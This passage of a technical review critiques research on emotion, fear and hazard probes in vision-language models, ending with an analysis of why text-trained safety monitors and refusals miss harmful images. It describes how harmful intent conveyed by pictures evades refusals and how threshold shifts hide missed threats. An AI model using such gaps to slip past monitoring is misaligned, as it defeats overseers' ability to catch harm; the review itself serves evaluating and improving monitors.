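Wang and colleagues argue that the modalities share valence and arousal rather than discrete emotions. Their probes transferred across modalities with scores of 0.853 for valence and 0.696 for arousal, compared with 0.558 for the five emotions. The scoring method is described only in the supplement, but the valence and arousal scores probably measure two-way choices (pleasant or unpleasant, intense or calm). If so, chance would be 50% for each, compared with 20% for the five emotions, and the raw scores wouldn't be comparable.

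If the scores are accuracies, the uneven mix of emotions is a second complication. Three of the five emotions are unpleasant (anger, fear and sadness) and three are intense (anger, fear and joy), so a probe that always gave the more common answer would be right 60% of the time on either axis. The table shows the scores after the earlier correction for chance, using both baselines.

| Transfer of | Reported score | Corrected for random guessing | Corrected for always giving the most common answer |
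|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.853 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Arousal | 0.696 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Five emotions | 0.558 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Valence keeps its advantage over the five emotions. Arousal doesn't, whichever baseline we use.

The five-way score itself leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the five-way probe is right 55.8% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other four emotions. Some of the errors will still have the right valence. If the text is sad, two of the four wrong answers (anger and fear) are also unpleasant. If it is joyful, one of the four (calm) is also pleasant. Over the whole set, 40% of the errors have the right valence, so the probe gets valence right with probability

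0.558 + 0.442 × 0.4 = 0.735

Arousal also splits the five emotions three to two, so a five-way probe that makes its mistakes at random would again score 0.735. The reported valence score, 0.853, is well above that, while the arousal score, 0.696, is slightly below it. A probe trained specifically on arousal therefore seems to have done no better than the five-way probe.

When Wang and colleagues removed the valence and arousal axes from the activations, five-way transfer fell to 17.6%, about chance. This supports their view that the transfer depends on those two axes, but their choice of emotions made that outcome likely. Joy is the only pleasant, intense emotion in the set, calm the only pleasant, mild one, and sadness the only unpleasant, mild one. A probe that detected only pleasantness and intensity could identify all three and, by guessing between anger and fear, reach 80% accuracy overall.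 A score of 56% therefore doesn't require any information beyond valence and arousal. A probe that could tell anger from fear across modalities would show that finer information also transfers, but the article gives no figure for that pair.

The article also plots all 375 inputs at layer 14 along the two axes. The three modalities overlap for each emotion, and the emotions are placed where psychologists would expect them. The plot is less convincing than it looks because fitting the axes to labels in 3,584 dimensions can by itself produce such an overlap on training points, and the caption doesn't mention held-out data.

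The arrangement replicated only partially in Phi-4-Multimodal, and the geometry in MiniCPM-o was unstable. Only the direction for joy held up in both Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4. Wang and colleagues attribute this to joy being the only emotion in the set that is both pleasant and intense. But calm is likewise the only pleasant emotion of low intensity, and sadness the only unpleasant one, so that can't be the whole reason.

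### Six emotions from seven sources

Xing and colleagues used much more material, and mostly measured geometry rather than the accuracy of a transferred probe. They studied anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Their text consisted of 1,200 stories per emotion from each of three language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-VL. In the stories they inspected from the two Qwen models, the emotion's name appeared less than 1% of the time. Their images for each emotion were 3,000 real faces from AffectNet, 281 to 500 from RAF-DB, 3,000 synthetic portraits and 3,000 synthetic scenes. For each source, they computed a separate set of six vectors at about two thirds of the depth of each of three models (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, all with about 8 billion parameters).

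The image vectors contain information about emotion. When used to classify new AffectNet faces, the vectors from Qwen3-VL were right 51.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for chance and 47.6% for asking the model directly. They correctly identified 93% of the happy faces but only 34% to 54% of the faces for each of the other emotions.

The cosines of 0.15 to 0.31 between text and image vectors are averages over the six emotions. All three models have a width of 4,096. At that width, the cosine of two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

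1 / √4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

For an average of six independent cosines, the standard deviation falls to about 0.006, so even 0.15 is more than 20 standard deviations from zero. This somewhat overstates the case, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and two unrelated vectors computed from them could therefore overlap more than random ones do. The overlap is probably real but small. Squaring the cosines shows that only 2% to 10% of a text vector's squared length lies along the matching image vector.

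For comparison, the table also shows how similar vectors are within the same modality. The ranges cover all three models. The held-out cosine comes from a stricter test, in which the researchers fitted a rotation on five emotions and measured how well it aligned the sixth. The last column counts the comparisons in which the held-out cosine was more than two standard deviations above what shuffled emotion labels gave.

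| Sources compared | Cosine before the fit | Held-out cosine | Clearly above shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sets of stories | 0.60 to 0.71 | 0.59 to 0.73 | 9 of 9 |
| Two sets of images | 0.30 to 0.68 | 0.27 to 0.66 | 18 of 18 |
| Stories and images other than RAF-DB | 0.16 to 0.31 | 0.29 to 0.53 | 27 of 27 |
| Stories and RAF-DB faces | 0.15 to 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.21 | 4 of 9 |

The lowest cosine between emotion vectors from two sets of images is 0.30, for AffectNet faces and synthetic scenes in Ministral-3. In the same model, the cosine between vectors from stories and synthetic portraits is 0.27. Switching from faces to scenes can therefore change an emotion's vector almost as much as switching from images to text.

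### What the held-out emotion adds

A rotation fitted on all six emotions gave cosines of 0.89 to 0.98 between text and image vectors, but it also gave 0.86 when random directions replaced the image vectors. With one emotion held out, the cosine for random directions fell to 0.

The five fitted emotions help to predict the direction of the sixth only if some pairs of emotions are more similar than others. For example, if fear is close to surprise and far from happiness in both text and images, a rotation that aligns surprise and happiness will also roughly align fear. The test therefore measures whether emotions have the same neighbours in text and images.

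Five pairs of vectors determine a rotation in only a few of the 4,096 dimensions. For the rest, Xing and colleagues chose the solution that changes the space least, so some of the held-out cosine is similarity that existed before the fit. The increase in cosine from the fit is therefore more informative than the final value. It was positive in all 27 comparisons between stories and AffectNet faces, synthetic portraits or synthetic scenes. In Qwen3-VL, for example, the held-out cosine between the model's own stories and AffectNet faces rose from 0.25 to 0.43.

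With RAF-DB, aligning five of the emotions lowered the cosine similarity for the held-out sixth in eight of nine comparisons. RAF-DB's small size is unlikely to be the reason. When the researchers cut AffectNet to 377 random images per class, its arrangement of emotions resembled that of the Qwen3-Max stories about as closely as before.

The problem seems to lie mostly in how the activations are arranged, particularly for disgust. In RAF-DB's test set, the 50 images most similar to the disgust vector were mainly happy (32% to 46%, depending on the model) or neutral (34% to 48%), and only 6% to 16% showed disgust. Yet when the researchers centred the activations and used the vectors as a six-way classifier, they recognised 48% to 60% of the disgusted faces. Probes trained on RAF-DB also classified 38% to 42% of AffectNet faces correctly, well above chance. The activations still contain information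 about emotion, but the two datasets evidently have different kinds of face under the same labels.

### Stimulus source matters more than the model

To separate the effects of source and model, Xing and colleagues listed the 15 distances between pairs of emotions in each set of vectors and computed the rank correlations between lists. The median correlation was 0.95 when two models processed the same stimuli and 0.66 when one model processed stimuli from two different sources. Much of that difference came from RAF-DB, which had a median correlation of only 0.04 with the other sources. Among the six remaining sources, the median was 0.75, still well below 0.95.

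They also report a second measure, centred kernel alignment, with medians of 0.99 across models and 0.90 across sources. This measure has a very high baseline here, so 0.90 does not show strong agreement. Six random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are all nearly perpendicular to one another, so two unrelated sets of six would have almost the same geometry and score close to 1. The rank correlations are easier to interpret because unrelated sets would average about 0.

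The comparison slightly favours the models, because they all processed the same stimuli, whereas two sources also differ by sampling error. InternVL3.5 is also built on a Qwen3 language model, so it may resemble Qwen3-VL more than an independent model would. But Ministral-3 agreed with both, even though its vectors for the same emotions are nearly perpendicular to theirs. The result is a problem for any study with only one collection per modality, including the main transfer test of Wang and colleagues. Repeating such a study on another model is easier than collecting new stimuli, but it probably tells us less about how general the emotion geometry is.

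The principal components of the six vectors were related to valence and arousal in a similar way to those from Qwen2.5-Omni. The first component explained 30% to 46% of the variation between emotions, and its median correlation with human ratings of valence was 0.90. The second had a median correlation of 0.58 with ratings of arousal. Each correlation is based on only six points. If a component were unrelated to the ratings and its values were normally distributed, a correlation of at least 0.58 in either direction would still occur about 23% of the time, and one of at least 0.90 about 1.5% of the time.

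Agreement with arousal also depended heavily on the source. Averaged over the three models, it ranged from 0.22 for synthetic portraits to 0.89 for RAF-DB, and from 0.28 to 0.80 among the three sets of stories. Keeping only the stimuli that Qwen3-VL labelled correctly raised agreement from about 0.3 to 0.8 for the Qwen3-Max stories, but lowered it from about 0.8 to 0.6 for the Qwen3-VL stories. Some of this instability may come from always comparing arousal with the second component, since arousal could lie along the third in some sets. RAF-DB had the best agreement with arousal but the worst agreement with the other sources, so vectors that match human ratings may not generalise to other sources.

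The valence result has its own weakness, because happiness is the only clearly pleasant emotion of the six. If people rated happiness at +1, surprise at 0 and the other four at −1, an axis that only separated happiness from the other five emotions would have a correlation of 0.88 with those ratings. For faces, such an axis might detect little more than a smile.

### One classifier for text, images, sound and brain recordings

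*Nine Emotion Centroids* uses a separate encoder for each modality: CLIP's text and image encoders, CLAP for audio, and CBraMod for electrical brain activity (EEG). In each encoder, it finds a valence axis and scores every input by its projection onto that axis. For text, images and audio, the axis is the first principal component of nine emotion averages. The paper then trains a logistic regression with two parameters, a slope and an intercept, on the projection scores of film reviews.

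This classifier reached an AUC of 0.961 on images, 0.764 on sounds and 0.828 on EEG. According to the paper, it was fitted without any labels from those modalities.

The slope and intercept can't affect the AUC, however, because any positive slope keeps the images in the same order as their own valence axis. The AUC of 0.961 therefore measures how well an axis computed from images works on images. If so, the AUC shouldn't depend on which modality the classifier learned from, and the paper's full matrix confirms that it doesn't.

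| Classifier trained on | Tested on text | Tested on images | Tested on audio | Tested on EEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.741 | 0.961 | 0.764 | 0.828 |
| Images | 0.725 | 0.960 | 0.764 | 0.828 |
| Audio | 0.725 | 0.961 | 0.751 | 0.828 |
| EEG | 0.725 | 0.961 | 0.764 | 0.867 |

The three transfer scores in each column are identical, so there are only four different scores among the twelve. An untrained classifier with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 would produce the same four. The scores on the diagonal differ slightly because they come from cross-validation within one modality.

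The information about valence comes from the target modality. To compute the image axis, someone must first sort about 50 images per emotion from EmoSet, which also supplies the test images. The audio axis uses sorted clips from ESC-50, which also supplies the test clips. For EEG, the first principal component failed, with an AUC of 0.512, because joy and fear both scored high on it. It seems to have picked up something more like arousal. The paper reports replacing it with an axis fitted directly to labels for pleasant and unpleasant recordings.

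Choosing the sign of each axis also requires outside information, so the paper picks the sign that gives that modality's own pleasant examples the higher average score. The paper doesn't report accuracy, which would have tested whether the cut-off learned from text also works for images.

One of the paper's baselines comes closer to testing whether sentiment carries over from text to images. A classifier trained on film reviews with all 768 dimensions of CLIP's text embedding, and apparently applied unchanged to image embeddings, reached an AUC of 0.771 on EmoSet images. The paper presents the valence axis as better because it scored 0.961, but that axis relied on images sorted by emotion. The baseline result is for CLIP's final embeddings and may not hold for the hidden activations of a language model.

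Some single-modality results also need correcting. In Llama-3-8B, the text axis had an AUC of 0.772 on film reviews, which the paper describes as 93% of the 0.828 achieved by a classifier trained on labels. Counting only the improvement over chance (0.5), the figure is 83%. The classifier is also a weak baseline, since the probes of Di Palma and colleagues correctly classified about 96% of film reviews with a very similar model.

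For audio, the paper reports a mean AUC of 0.906 for telling each of 50 kinds of sound from the other 49 along the valence axis, but no single axis can produce a mean that high. Even if the 50 kinds lined up along the axis without overlapping, a kind in the middle would have half of the others on each side, so its AUC would be about 0.5. Reversing the axis for each kind whenever that helped would raise the average to only 0.755, the highest possible for categories of equal size. The 0.906 must have been computed in some way other than the one the paper describes. The reported AUC of 0.764 for telling pleasant sounds from unpleasant ones is possible with a single axis.

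Within each encoder, whether for text, images or sound, emotions seem to differ mainly in valence, so a few sorted examples are enough to find a usable axis. The paper also reports a small but statistically significant alignment between the scores on the three axes, which it presents as evidence of partly shared structure. This is a much weaker result than a single classifier that works on all three modalities would be.

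### Which parts of emotion carry over

| | Wang and colleagues | Xing and colleagues | *Nine Emotion Centroids* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried between modalities | A complete linear probe | A rotation fitted on five emotions | A slope and an intercept |
| Valence | Transfers well, 0.71 after correction | Agrees with ratings in most sources | Readable in each encoder along its own axis |
| Arousal | Transfers weakly, 0.39 after correction | Varies greatly between sources | Not tested for transfer |
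| Separate emotions | Above chance, but valence and arousal could explain it | Similar neighbours in text and images, except with RAF-DB | Not tested for transfer |

The evidence for information shared across modalities is strongest for valence, and the most direct evidence is the probe transfer in Qwen2.5-Omni. Some arousal information probably carries over too, but a probe that depends on it could easily fail on a new dataset. For individual emotions, the held-out tests are the strongest evidence, but they are inconclusive. If the six emotions had similar levels of valence and arousal in text and images, a rotation fitted on five could predict much of the sixth without any finer information. A better test would compare emotions with similar valence and arousal, such as anger and fear.

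Wang and colleagues' stimulus set is large enough to show that something transfers from sound and pictures to text, but too small to show which emotions do. A test on anger and fear would have only 50 texts, so an accuracy of 60% would be 1.4 standard errors above chance.

Xing and colleagues have enough examples, but language models wrote all of their stories, so none of their comparisons between text and images uses human-written text. The instructions asked for stories about a character who feels the emotion and for synthetic portraits with an expressive face. Both probably produce clearer and more stereotyped emotion than ordinary writing and photographs contain. On average, the synthetic portraits matched the stories best and the real faces in RAF-DB matched them worst. In some comparisons, the real faces in AffectNet matched the stories nearly as well as the portraits, so the finding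 isn't limited to synthetic images, but it may be weaker for everyday material.

The same label can also mean different things. "Fear" can describe what a character in a story feels, how a person in a portrait looks, or a frightening scene with nobody in it. Averaged over the six emotions, the vectors from AffectNet faces had cosine similarities of 0.55 to 0.68 with those from synthetic portraits, but only 0.30 to 0.44 with those from synthetic scenes. A direction computed from frightened faces may therefore not identify frightening scenes well, even though both are images.

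## Threat and danger across text and images

Researchers train threat probes on inputs labelled "threatening" or "harmless", and they have used such labels for at least four different things. The label can mean that a photograph shows, or a sentence describes, a dangerous scene. It can mean fear, either in someone's face or in the person looking at the picture. It can mean that a helpful answer to the user's request would let someone do damage. Or it can mean whether the model refuses or answers the input.

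A user might ask a model to caption a news photograph of a burning block of flats. The scene is dangerous and may frighten a viewer, even if the firefighters in it look calm. The request is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it. A danger probe should score this input high, while a probe for harmful requests or for refusals should score it low.

| Input | Danger in the scene | Fear | Harmful request | Refusal |
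|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning flats, "write a caption" | Yes | Perhaps in the viewer | No | Unlikely |
| Screaming face on a fairground ride, "what is she feeling?" | No | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Quiet office, "write an email that tricks the staff into revealing their passwords" | No | No | Yes | Likely |
| No picture, "how do I kill a Python process?" | No | No | No | Possible in an overcautious model |

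In most collections these properties tend to occur together, so a probe can do well by detecting whichever is easiest to detect. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, wanted to stop their probes from simply detecting objects such as weapons, so they took the model's behaviour into account. Their positive class contains harmful inputs that the model refused, and their negative class contains safe inputs that it answered. They discarded all other inputs, such as harmful requests that the model answered, but only these could show whether a probe detects harm or refusal. This ambiguity matters less than it would in a monitor, because they used the probes only to shortlist individual units for further tests.

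### Fear in photographs of whole scenes

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, looked for fear in the activations of each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The photographs came from FindingEmo, a collection in which online annotators rated the overall emotion of each scene. Zhou combined the annotations "apprehension", "fear" and "terror" into a class called fear/threat and compared it with happiness, sadness and neutral scenes. Despite its name, the class measures only fear. Scenes were included because an annotator found them frightening or saw frightened people in them, and nobody checked whether they contained danger.

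The study's selection of images widened the difference. Zhou wanted to use the results in a steering experiment on earthquake damage, so the emotion images could not contain anything similar. The screening excluded pictures related to damaged buildings, disasters, war, wildfire and construction sites, and would probably have excluded the burning flats too. It removed 45% of the images in the fear/threat class but only 7% of those in the happiness class.

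Zhou trained the probes on 211 images per class and tested them on another 70 per class. Balanced accuracy (the average recall across the four classes) rose from 0.250 at layer 0, which is chance, to 0.714 at layer 22 of 28. Fear/threat was the hardest class to recognise, with a recall of 0.629, or 44 of the 70 images. Recall was 0.700 for neutral scenes, 0.729 for sadness and 0.800 for happiness.

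Linear regressions on the same activations predicted the annotators' valence ratings fairly well, with an R² of 0.729 at layer 22 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). The best R² for arousal was only 0.297, at layer 26. This matches the cross-modal results for Qwen2.5-Omni, where valence transferred much better than arousal.

Valence and arousal can't easily explain how the probe told fear from sadness. The annotators rated fearful scenes slightly less unpleasant than sad ones and, contrary to what one would expect, slightly less intense (3.41 against 3.75 on a scale from 0 to 6). The valence ratings of the two classes differ by 0.44 standard deviations. If they were normally distributed, a classifier using only those ratings would tell fear from sadness about 59% of the time. The probe got 68% of the same images right, even though it also had to rule out happiness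 and neutrality. This comparison is rough because individual ratings are noisy, but the probe seems to use something more specific than unpleasantness. That could be danger or typical content, such as tears in the sad pictures.

The probe may also be detecting the answer the model is about to give. Zhou's prompt asked the model to choose one of the four emotions, and the probes read the last token of that prompt. Zhou treats this position as safe because accuracy there was at chance at layer 0, compared with 0.661 at the first token of the answer. But layer 0 is at chance because the last prompt token is the same for every picture. By layer 22, the activations at that token could well encode the forthcoming answer. The model's own answers had a balanced accuracy of 0.657 on the test images, not far below the probe's 0.714.

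### Hazards that depend on arrangement

A frightening scene usually looks frightening, but many hazards depend on where things are. For example, a worker is in danger beside an excavator but not fifty metres away from it. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) tested the objects and the spatial relation between them separately.

Zhou erased the workers from photographs of construction sites, then pasted one of them back in two positions, close to the excavator and far from it. This produced 355 pairs of images, each pair sharing the same background, machine and worker. Because of this matching and a split that kept each pair together, the near/far probe couldn't succeed by recognising the site or just detecting the worker and excavator. The table gives AUCs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

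| What is being scored | Test images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the presence of a worker | Unedited photographs | 1.000 |
| Probe for the presence of an excavator | Unedited photographs | 0.999 |
| Probe for near or far | Edited pairs | 0.824 |
| The model's own answer, "hazard" or "safe" | Edited pairs | 0.681 |
| Probe for near or far | Unedited photographs with both objects | 0.521 |
| The model's own answer | Unedited photographs with both objects | 0.557 |

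A probe could also read the relation in InternVL3.5-8B, with an AUC of 0.913 on the edited pairs, compared with 0.633 for that model's answers. In Qwen2.5-VL, the probe's AUC never rose above about 0.70 inside the vision encoder and peaked at layer 21 of the language model. The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder reached only 0.548 at that layer, so the relation seems to be spread over many features.

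The near-perfect scores for the objects do not establish that the probes detected the objects, because a probe that recognised only which collection a photograph came from would also have scored close to 1. The photographs without an excavator all came from a dataset of construction workers, those without a worker apparently came from a dataset of excavators, and those with both came from a third collection. Zhou later applied the probes to new photographs and reports that they found a worker in 96% and an excavator in 100%, but every photograph in that set contains both, so false detections were impossible.

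The near/far probe has the better controls, but it failed on a harder test of 140 unedited photographs, half of which showed a worker inside an excavator's operating radius. Its AUC was 0.521, with a standard error of about 0.05. Zhou points out that real sites have several workers, partly hidden from view, and that human judges decided whether a worker was inside the radius, whereas the labels for the edited pairs were based on distance in the picture. The modality did not change, so ordinary dataset shift can evidently be enough to make a hazard probe fail.

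Zhou also reports a broader hazard probe, trained at layer 0, that kept an AUC of 0.793 on the unedited photographs. This score may be inflated, because at least 50 of the 70 positive test images seem to have been used in training too. The training set seems to have included 50 photographs of workers inside the radius, and the source collection has only 70 such photographs, all of which are in the test set.

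### Before and after harm becomes visible

Robot models can be used to study timing. In *Beyond Behaviour*, Vo and Phung (2026) distinguish a hazard, a potential source of harm, from danger, which they define as the visible occurrence of its physical consequences. A mug at the edge of a table is a hazard, and the mug breaking on the floor is danger. They showed frames from about 1,500 videos of household robots causing harm to three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements.

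They didn't train a probe. They measured how unusual the change in an activation was from one sampled frame to the next, about 0.1 seconds later:

Q = √( Σ (δ(j) − μ(j))² / σ(j)² ), summed over the numbers j in the activation

where δ(j) is the change per second in the j-th number, and μ(j) and σ(j) are the mean and standard deviation of such changes in calm frames, before any harm is visible. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by nearly zero.) The calm frames came from other videos than the one being scored.

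In the vision encoders and language backbones, Q rose as the harm approached and peaked when it became visible. The parts that generate the robot's movements responded less. However, Q measures change of any kind, including the motion of a falling mug. The calm frames also come from the start of a clip, and generated videos drift as they go on, so drift could raise Q in the later frames. When Vo and Phung compared frames from the same second of a clip, Q no longer rose before the harm in one of the two video collections, although it still peaked when the harm became visible. Controlling for motion and changes in appearance reduced the difference in Q to about a third of its original size. One model, GR00T N1.7, showed unusual language activations after the harm appeared even with controls for time, visual change and type of danger.

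The models' first movements were mostly towards the danger. These movements were not compared with those for calm frames, so they don't show that the danger affected the movement. Every frame came with the instruction "complete the household task", so the models may have been attempting whatever task the scene suggested.

The biggest limitation for a threat monitor is that the calm frames may already contain the hazard. The mug at the edge of the table, for example, counts as calm. A monitor that responds only after the mug falls is too late to prevent the accident, and Q wasn't designed to detect the hazard before then.

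### Safety signals learned from text

Most research on harmful content concerns harmful requests and refusals. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) compared how often models refuse the same content as text and as pictures. They collected 20,531 images of guns, knives, blood, pornography, insulting gestures, alcohol and cigarettes, and had a model write a caption for each. They asked three vision-language models to describe the toxic content. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic response for 86.9% of the captions about guns but 5.7% of the pictures of guns. The figures for LLaVA-1.6 were 51.9% and 2.0%. No model exceeded 6% on pictures in any category.

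They concluded that training had not brought the hidden activations for pictures close enough to those for matching text, so the layers that trigger a refusal didn't detect the content. That may be right, but the label combines several of the meanings above. Describing a photograph of a beer is hardly harmful, so a low refusal rate for such requests isn't obviously a fault.

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a probe transfers between text and image inputs in two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They used safe and unsafe requests, each with a related picture, and replaced the picture with a caption for the text version. The probes used activations from the last token.

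| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Request and caption | Request and caption | About 90% |
| Request and picture | Request and picture | About 65% |
| Request and caption | Request and picture | About 60% |

When inputs included pictures, the text-trained probe classified about 95% of the safe ones as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the pictures moving the activations towards the average for safe text. Even a blank picture did so to some extent.

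A shift can't be the whole explanation. If it were, a probe trained on inputs with pictures should learn a new cut-off and do about as well as the text probe does on text, but it reached only about 65%. When part of a request's meaning is in a picture, these models apparently have little linearly readable information at the last token about whether the request is unsafe. The image tokens may contain more, but the probes didn't read them.

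Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, found a similar asymmetry in LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision with a simpler measurement. They computed the cosine similarity between last-token activations for 100 pairs of normal inputs and 100 pairs that each combined a normal input with a malicious one. For text, the average similarities of the two groups began to diverge around layer 9, and the gap was largest near layer 20. When the inputs included pictures and only the picture was harmful, they saw no significant gap in layers 9 to 20.

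They describe these "safety layers" as inactive for harmful pictures, but the measurement cannot establish that. When activations share a large component, small differences between them barely change the cosine. For example, the activations (10, 0) and (10, 1) have a cosine of 0.995, even though the second number separates them perfectly. A trained probe at layer 15 could therefore separate the inputs even if the average cosine shows no difference.

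### Pictures with a neutral request

In experiments like these, the wording of the request often contains clues to harm. Li, Zhang and colleagues removed these clues by using the same request for every picture, telling the model to list detailed steps for the activity shown. They tested ten models on 472 harmful intentions, presented either as a picture of a scene or as an image of the written text. They also paired the harmful pictures with unrelated safe questions. GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal.

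| Model | Harmful picture, neutral request | Harmful text as an image, neutral request | Harmful picture, unrelated safe question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1% | 78.8% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.3% | 72.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.2% | 95.1% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.7% | 97.6% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.4% | 100.0% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50.8% | 93.9% | 17.5% |
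| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.8% | 89.2% | 5.5% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.4% | 87.1% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.1% | 99.5% | 17.4% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 10.4% | 61.7% | 3.5% |

Every model refused the written text more often than the picture, with average rates of 88% and 65% across the ten models. The gap ranged from 6 points in Qwen3-VL-8B to 51 in GLM-4.1V. Newer models seem much better at refusing than those of 2024, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

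Li and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on how much harmful text the model can read in the image, which is the rendered-text confound again. A simpler possibility is that some of the pictures did not convey the harmful intention clearly enough to justify a refusal. A picture of someone mixing chemicals leaves open an intention that a written sentence would state outright. Adding plain captions of the same pictures would help separate the two explanations. Li and colleagues also call the pictures natural, but the ones in this test came either from an existing benchmark that relies heavily on generated images or directly from an image generator.

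The neutral request asks for the steps, which becomes a request for bomb-making instructions when the picture shows a bomb being built. The test therefore measures whether a picture can make a request harmful. The last column of the table is closer to the burning flats example, because the picture is alarming and the question is harmless. Nine of the ten models refused fewer than 26% of those inputs, compared with 1% to 6% of the safe questions when there was no picture. An alarming picture therefore raises the refusal rate, but a refusal probe would still miss most alarming pictures.

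The paper's other main claim is that about five directions capture safety for text, while capturing it for images takes at least 50. For each modality, Li and colleagues found the k directions that best separate harmful from safe activations at one layer, and measured how many percentage points of the refusal rate depended on them. They used random directions as a control. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL.

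| Directions | Text | Text, random | Images | Images, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 11 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 40 | 13 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 25 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 43 | 16 |

The effect for images keeps growing up to 50 directions, but so does the effect of random directions. After subtracting the random effect, the effect for images is 25 points for one direction, 22 for five, 27 for ten and 28 for 50, so one direction produces nearly all of it. Before this correction, the effect for text levels off after five directions. The corrected effect for text is very small, never exceeding 5 points.

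Li and colleagues take it as confirmation that the corrected effect for images grows from 22 points with five directions to 28 with 50. Their figure for a single direction makes that hard to accept, at least for this model. In the four models where they could measure the effect on images, the uncorrected effect grew by 9 to 35 points from five directions to 50, compared with 1 to 5 points for text. They also say they can't distinguish the dimensionality of visual safety from that of visual information in general. The difference between five and 50 directions is therefore not a reason to expect a linear probe to fail on harmful images.

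### A text-trained monitor at a fixed threshold

A monitor based on a probe raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds a threshold t. Suppose its developers have chosen t on text so that it misses 10% of threats and raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless inputs. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and harmless texts average 0, then t is 1.28 and threatening texts average 2.56. On images, with the same spread of scores,

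missed threats = Φ(t − average score of threats)

false alarms = Φ(average score of harmless inputs − t)

The table applies these formulas to 10,000 images, of which 100 are threatening. The last row uses the error rates that Zou and colleagues report for pictures.

| Image scores | Missed threats, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for text | 10 | 990 | 0.97 |
| All lower by 1 | 39 | 110 | 0.97 |
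| All higher by 1 | 1 | 3,850 | 0.97 |
| As in Zou and colleagues | 70 | 495 | 0.79 |

A downward shift is more dangerous than an upward one because it can look like an improvement. The number of alarms falls from 1,080 to about 170, and nobody reviews the threats that the monitor missed. An upward shift is noticeable, but reviewers who face nearly 4,000 alarms for 99 real threats may stop reading the alarms.

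If the scores have only shifted, a new threshold solves the problem. Signal detection theory, which Zhou applies to building inspections, provides a check. With H as the share of threats detected and F as the share of harmless inputs that raise an alarm, the separation between the two classes is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

On text, d′ is 2.56 in this example, and a uniform shift in scores leaves it unchanged. With the image rates from Zou and colleagues, H is 0.30 and F is 0.05, so d′ falls to 1.12. The average score is 1.81 lower than on text for unsafe inputs, but only 0.36 lower for safe ones. If developers lowered the threshold until 10% of safe images raised an alarm, the monitor would still miss 56 of the 100 unsafe images. These figures are approximate because the paper gives only an overall accuracy of about 90% for text, and the calculation assumes equal error rates for safe and unsafe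 text. But most of the decline in detection clearly comes from lost separation between safe and unsafe scores, which a new threshold can't restore.

It is also hard to predict whether a shift will be towards safety or danger. In the excavator study, both models' answers erred towards danger. InternVL3.5's hazard score averaged 8.03 with the worker far away and rose by only 1.03 when the worker was close, so with a threshold of 0 it raised an alarm for every image. Refusal rates in newer models don't shift consistently in either direction. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, adding a blank picture to a harmful written request raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 85.6% to 95.6% but lowered GLM-4.1V's from 79.2% to 71.8%.

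A threat monitor trained on text shouldn't be trusted on images until someone has tested it on labelled images in the same model. The direct evidence of failure comes from two small, old models. Probes may well transfer better in newer models, but a model's higher refusal rate doesn't show that a particular probe works. The test images also have to be labelled for the kind of threat the monitor is meant to detect. Zou and colleagues studied unsafe requests, and none of the studies above trained a probe on sentences about danger and tested it on photographs of danger.

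Such a test should include cases like the burning flats, where the scene is dangerous but the request is not, and enough threats to measure the miss rate. With 100 threatening images, a true miss rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 39%. The first result to check is the AUC. If it is as high on images as on text, choosing a new threshold on images may be enough. If it is much lower, the probe needs training on images too.

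## Whether the representation survives a change of task

A threat monitor has to work whatever the user asks the model to do. One user might ask for a caption for a photograph of burning flats, and another might ask how many windows the building has. If the developers built the monitor's probe only on inputs that included the question "Is this dangerous?", they don't know whether it works for either user.

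Testing the probe on another modality doesn't show whether the representation survives a change of task if the question stays the same. If every text and image comes with "What emotion is this?", a probe at the last token could transfer across modalities by detecting the answer the model is about to give rather than a percept of the emotion. The fear probe trained by Zhou may also detect the model's upcoming answer.

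### A crossed design

A researcher can separate the effects of modality and instruction by varying them independently. The inputs are joyful or frightening texts and images, each paired with one of three instructions: name the emotion, describe the content, or count the animals. The two modalities and three instructions give six conditions. The researcher trains a probe in one condition and tests it, unchanged, in all six. Joyful and frightening inputs need the same mix of animal counts, because otherwise the count would correlate with the emotion.

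The table shows the expected AUCs for a probe trained on texts with the instruction to name the emotion. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages for joy and fear are 2 apart in texts and 1.5 apart in images, along the same direction. A task-dependent concept remains just as readable under the other two instructions, but its direction turns by 60°. An answer signal is present only when the model is about to name an emotion.

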